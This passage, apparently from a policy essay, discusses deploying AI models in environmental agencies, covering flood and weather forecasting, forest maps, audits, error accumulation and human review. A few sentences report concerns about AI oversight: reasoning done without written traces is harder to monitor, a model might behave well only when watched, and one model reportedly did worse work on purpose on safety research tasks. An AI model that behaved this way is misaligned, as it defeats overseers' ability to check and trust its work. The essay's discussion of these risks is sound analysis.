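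News reports are a sensible substitute, but they depend on press coverage as well as flooding. Suppose two cities each have ten flash floods, and newspapers report nine in one city and two in the other. A perfect model that forecasts all ten in both would appear to have raised one false alarm in the first city and eight in the second. A worse model that had learned to predict few floods in the second city would score better there. The people with the fewest reporters could end up with the fewest warnings, and the test would not show this.

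### Conservation and resource agencies

The spread of AI in conservation is harder to gauge. Reynolds, Beery and colleagues (2024), in *The potential for AI to revolutionize conservation*, asked 27 conservation and AI specialists for promising uses of AI, and the panel narrowed 104 ideas to 21. The 21 include better predictions of biodiversity loss and AI advisers for conservationists. The panel ranked ideas partly by how likely they were to come about, so the list is evidence of what experts expected in 2024, not of what agencies now use.

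The evidence from individual cases is mixed. The Food and Agriculture Organization uses Google's embeddings, and the British Bat Survey relies on a neural network. But Rana and Varshney found in 2021 that foresters were slow to adopt algorithms, and by 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency had deployed only one AI system that it classed as high-impact. Nobody can say that deployment is outrunning checks across conservation as a whole without a count of the models in use and the decisions they affect. The strongest evidence that it is comes from particular products, such as forest maps whose makers never released their plot locations.

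### How far off is an explanation?

In April 2025, two months after ECMWF launched AIFS, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company's goal was to reach the point by 2027 where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". He also bet that within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035) it would offer a dependable "MRI for AI", a scan that could diagnose problems even in very advanced models.

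Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized language model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would put the share found at 3% or less. More encouragingly, in one exercise a team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some of them using interpretability tools.

According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work. By December 2026, it gave more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

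Anthropic could still meet its 2027 goal despite these changes. A tool can detect most problems without explaining everything in a model, and work on real incidents may well be the quickest way to build such a tool. But two leading teams are now putting less effort into explaining models completely, so an agency shouldn't plan on having a complete explanation soon.

Some existing checks may also be getting weaker. Lindsey reports growing concern that people will catch fewer problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An agency that drafts environmental reviews with language models could therefore find a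 more capable model's written reasoning less useful as a record.

Meanwhile, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

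METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took a small team 11 weeks, and outsiders can't fully check it. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

METR measured a company that builds general-purpose models, so its figure doesn't apply directly to flood networks or forest maps. The figure matters to environmental agencies mainly because AI agents now help build specialised models too, including Xia's river model. That model is readable, though, so faster research can also produce models that are easier to check.

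An audit's ability to keep up with deployment depends on how long the audit takes and how long each version of the model stays in use. The first version of ECMWF's AI ensemble ran for 45 weeks. If an auditor had started on launch day and needed 11 weeks, as METR did, the findings would have applied for the remaining 34 weeks. If a new version came out every 12 weeks, they would apply for only one week. An agency can lengthen this period without any advance in interpretability by automating its tests or upgrading less often.

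### What makes a risk unmanaged?

Even if nobody can explain a model, its risks may still be managed. A risk is unmanaged if nobody is responsible for measuring it, limiting it or paying for the damage. Somebody always bears the loss when things go wrong, but they may never have agreed to take on that risk, as when a farmer loses a sale because of a bad map.

The table applies this definition to four uses. The entries are partly interpretation, since contracts and national laws differ.

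| Use | Who measures the errors? | Who can limit the harm? | Who has to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI weather forecast | ECMWF and national weather services | Forecasters, who decide on warnings | Usually nobody |
| Flood forecast for an ungauged river | Google, but on other rivers | Local authorities, if they have the staff | Usually nobody |
| Modified soil bacterium | The company and the assessors | The regulator, through the permit | The operator, where liability rules apply |
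| Forest map used to reject a coffee farm | The map-maker, but only average accuracy | The buyer, who has no duty to | Nobody, so the farmer bears the loss |

The coffee farm comes closest to an unmanaged risk. Someone is responsible for the bacterium's risk at every stage, although its enzyme may be just as hard to explain as the map. Rules that require an outside audit would help with measurement, but they cover few environmental uses, and an audit alone doesn't make anyone pay.

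### How unnoticed errors add up

Suppose a model makes 1,000 permit decisions a day and 1% of them are wrong. If nobody notices for 90 days, the number of wrong decisions is

1,000 × 0.01 × 90 = 900

Halving the error rate would prevent 450 of the 900 wrong decisions, and so would noticing the problem in half the time. Developers tend to concentrate on the error rate, but an agency may find it much cheaper to notice the problem sooner. If it picks ten decisions a day at random and checks them properly, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong decision within 30 days. By then the model will have made about 300 wrong decisions instead of 900.

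Finding errors early helps even more if the agency can reverse them. Say each wrongly refused permit costs the applicant $10 a day until somebody corrects it. If the agency discovers the problem on day 90, the 900 wrong refusals have lasted 45 days on average and cost applicants about $405,000. If it discovers the problem on day 45, there are half as many refusals and they have lasted half as long on average, so they cost a quarter as much, about $101,000.

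Now suppose that each wrong decision allows somebody to clear a hectare of old forest. Discovering the problem on day 45 saves 450 hectares, but the other 450 are already gone and won't grow back within a lifetime. For decisions like these, the agency has to catch errors before anyone acts on them. It could delay every approval by 30 days, including those for honest applicants, and use that time for the random checks. If a check found a fault, the agency could suspend the pending approvals and review them before anyone felled a tree.

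Some harms are too serious for an error rate measured over thousands of decisions to be reassuring. Even one wrong decision is unacceptable if it lets a modified organism spread so far that it can't be recovered.

### When many agencies share a model

Sharing a model makes errors happen at many agencies at once. Suppose 20 agencies each make 1,000 decisions a day, and any model has a 5% chance per year of developing a fault like the one above. With 20 separate models, one agency a year has the fault on average, and it makes 900 wrong decisions before anyone notices. If all 20 agencies share one model, about once in 20 years they all have the fault together and make 18,000 wrong decisions. Both arrangements average 900 wrong decisions a year, but when the shared model fails, no agency has a working system that the others can borrow, and appeals arrive everywhere at once.

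A shared model also gives the agencies more chances to notice a fault. If each of them checks ten random decisions a day and they pool the results, they check 200 a day and have a 95% chance of finding an error within two days. By then they will have made at most about 400 wrong decisions between them. If they don't pool results, each of the 20 agencies may take a month to find the error, and together they will have made about 6,000 wrong decisions. Pooling helps less if the fault affects only one kind of forest or one region, since most of the other agencies' checks would then be irrelevant.

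Weather services already share models on a large scale. On AIFS's first full day of operation, ECMWF sent the model's forecasts to 46 sites around the world, and anyone can download the forecasts or the model's weights. Weather services have also long compared forecasts with observations. Users of forest maps have no comparable routine for reporting errors to one another. If five importers each discover that a map shows shaded coffee as forest, they may each correct their own records without telling the map-maker.

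### The cost of waiting

Agencies that refuse to use a model until somebody can explain it may leave people without any forecast. Floods affect more than 250 million people a year, according to Google. Many live where there is no river gauge and no forecaster. WMO points out that AI forecasting models, once trained, often need much less computing than traditional ones, so countries that could never afford a supercomputer can produce their own forecasts. In Malawi, forecasters are testing a Norwegian AI model against their existing forecasts. In West Africa, where weather radar is limited, another project uses satellite data to predict rainfall over the next few hours.

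These are strong reasons to deploy early, but testing is often hardest in the places with the most to gain. WMO warns that AI models may do less well in regions with few observations and during rare events. Suppose a town without any flood warnings has ten floods in 20 years. A timely warning saves $1 million in damage, and each evacuation costs $100,000. If a model predicts six of the floods and raises six false alarms, the town saves $6 million and spends $1.2 million. If it predicts only one flood and raises 11 false alarms, the town loses $200,000 overall, and people may stop listening to the warnings.

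Without a record of the river's levels, nobody can tell which of these models the town has. That isn't a good reason to withhold the forecasts, because the town can start keeping a record the day the forecasts begin. A painted post in the river and a volunteer with a notebook would be enough to show, after some years, whether the warnings are worth following. Explaining the model's weights would take longer and tell the town less about its river.

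### Tools that worked before anyone understood them

Doctors have often used treatments long before anyone could explain them. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't work out the main way it relieves pain and inflammation until 1971. Doctors still don't fully understand how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. They rely on trials, tested doses and monitoring the patient throughout the operation.

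Steam power is a closer match to unmanaged risk. Engineers built steam engines for more than a century before physicists set out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850, and boilers kept exploding after that. Mill owners and engineers in Manchester founded an association to inspect boilers in 1854. In 1866, an American company began selling boiler inspection together with insurance, so the company that measured the danger would also lose money if an insured boiler exploded.

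The comparison with drugs makes AI models look more trustworthy than they are, for two reasons. Aspirin is the same drug from year to year, but a new version of a model may behave differently from the last. Drug trials also enrol people who resemble future patients, while forest maps often cover places far from any training plot. AI weather forecasts go through something like a continuous trial, since each can soon be checked against the actual weather, but most forest maps do not.

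Interpretability isn't always necessary for safe use, nor is it sufficient. A fisheries manager can understand every term in a quota formula and still allow overfishing, because a readable model can rest on a wrong estimate of the stock. Understanding a model is most useful where outcome tests fail, as with rare events, irreversible harm and organisms without a natural counterpart.

Amodei adds another such case, in which a model behaves well when people are watching and badly otherwise. Even a large number of output tests could then miss the problem. This is a serious concern for language models that act as agents, and OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had quietly done worse work on some safety research tasks. It is hard to see how the concern would apply to a network that predicts river flow from rainfall.

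Amodei also writes that opacity keeps AI out of many safety-critical uses, because a few mistakes could be very harmful. Weather services have deployed AI anyway, with physics-based models and human forecasters as backup.

### Can people catch a model's errors?

Nearly every policy on AI relies on human review. *Spotlighting Opportunity*, a 2026 publication by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), sets three conditions for using AI well in decisions, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Earth Today* (2026). People must supervise the models, developers must build sustainability into them, and AI must be integrated with the growing supply of satellite data. Only the first condition deals with errors. UNEP argues that supervision is needed because models draw statistical inferences from past data and lack the understanding of context that a decision about a particular site requires.

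UNEP's example is its Methane Alert and Response System, which looks for large methane leaks in satellite data and notifies governments and companies. At least two analysts independently review every leak that the AI flags. Reviewing only flagged leaks can't reveal the ones the AI missed, but analysts sometimes find those too, and UNEP uses them to improve the models.

A second reviewer helps more when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each analyst wrongly accepts 20% of false detections and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 4%. If they tend to make the same mistakes, for example because a bright rooftop looks like methane to everyone, the figure could be close to 20%. UNEP's protocol is well designed, but the account of it doesn't include figures for how many errors the analysts catch, and Ammar and colleagues don't give any for the bat survey either.

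The best measurements of how well experts catch a model's errors come from medicine. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 46%. These percentages may not carry over to methane analysts, because their job is different and the researchers had planted the wrong suggestions. But they show that even experts can accept a model's wrong answer and make an error they would probably have avoided on their own.

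Full review also takes a lot of staff time. If a careful look at each of the 1,000 daily permit decisions takes two minutes, reviewing them all takes about 33 hours a day, or more than four full-time reviewers. Having a second reviewer check each decision independently doubles that. Under pressure, reviewers will spend less time on each case, or the agency will review fewer cases.

Even poor reviewers can be useful if the agency counts their corrections. If the model makes ten wrong decisions a day, reviewers who catch only 20% will catch two on the first day. That leaves eight uncorrected, but the sudden rise in corrections could alert the agency to the fault within a week or so, long before day 90. If nobody counts, each reviewer fixes a few odd cases and assumes the model is otherwise fine.

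Reviewers also need to stay in practice. Reynolds and colleagues list the loss of essential conservation skills among the dangers of adopting AI, and an ecologist who spends five years approving a model's labels may become worse at identifying bats. An agency could have reviewers judge some cases before they see the model's answer. This would keep their skills up, and comparing their judgements before and after seeing the answer would show how often it changes their minds.
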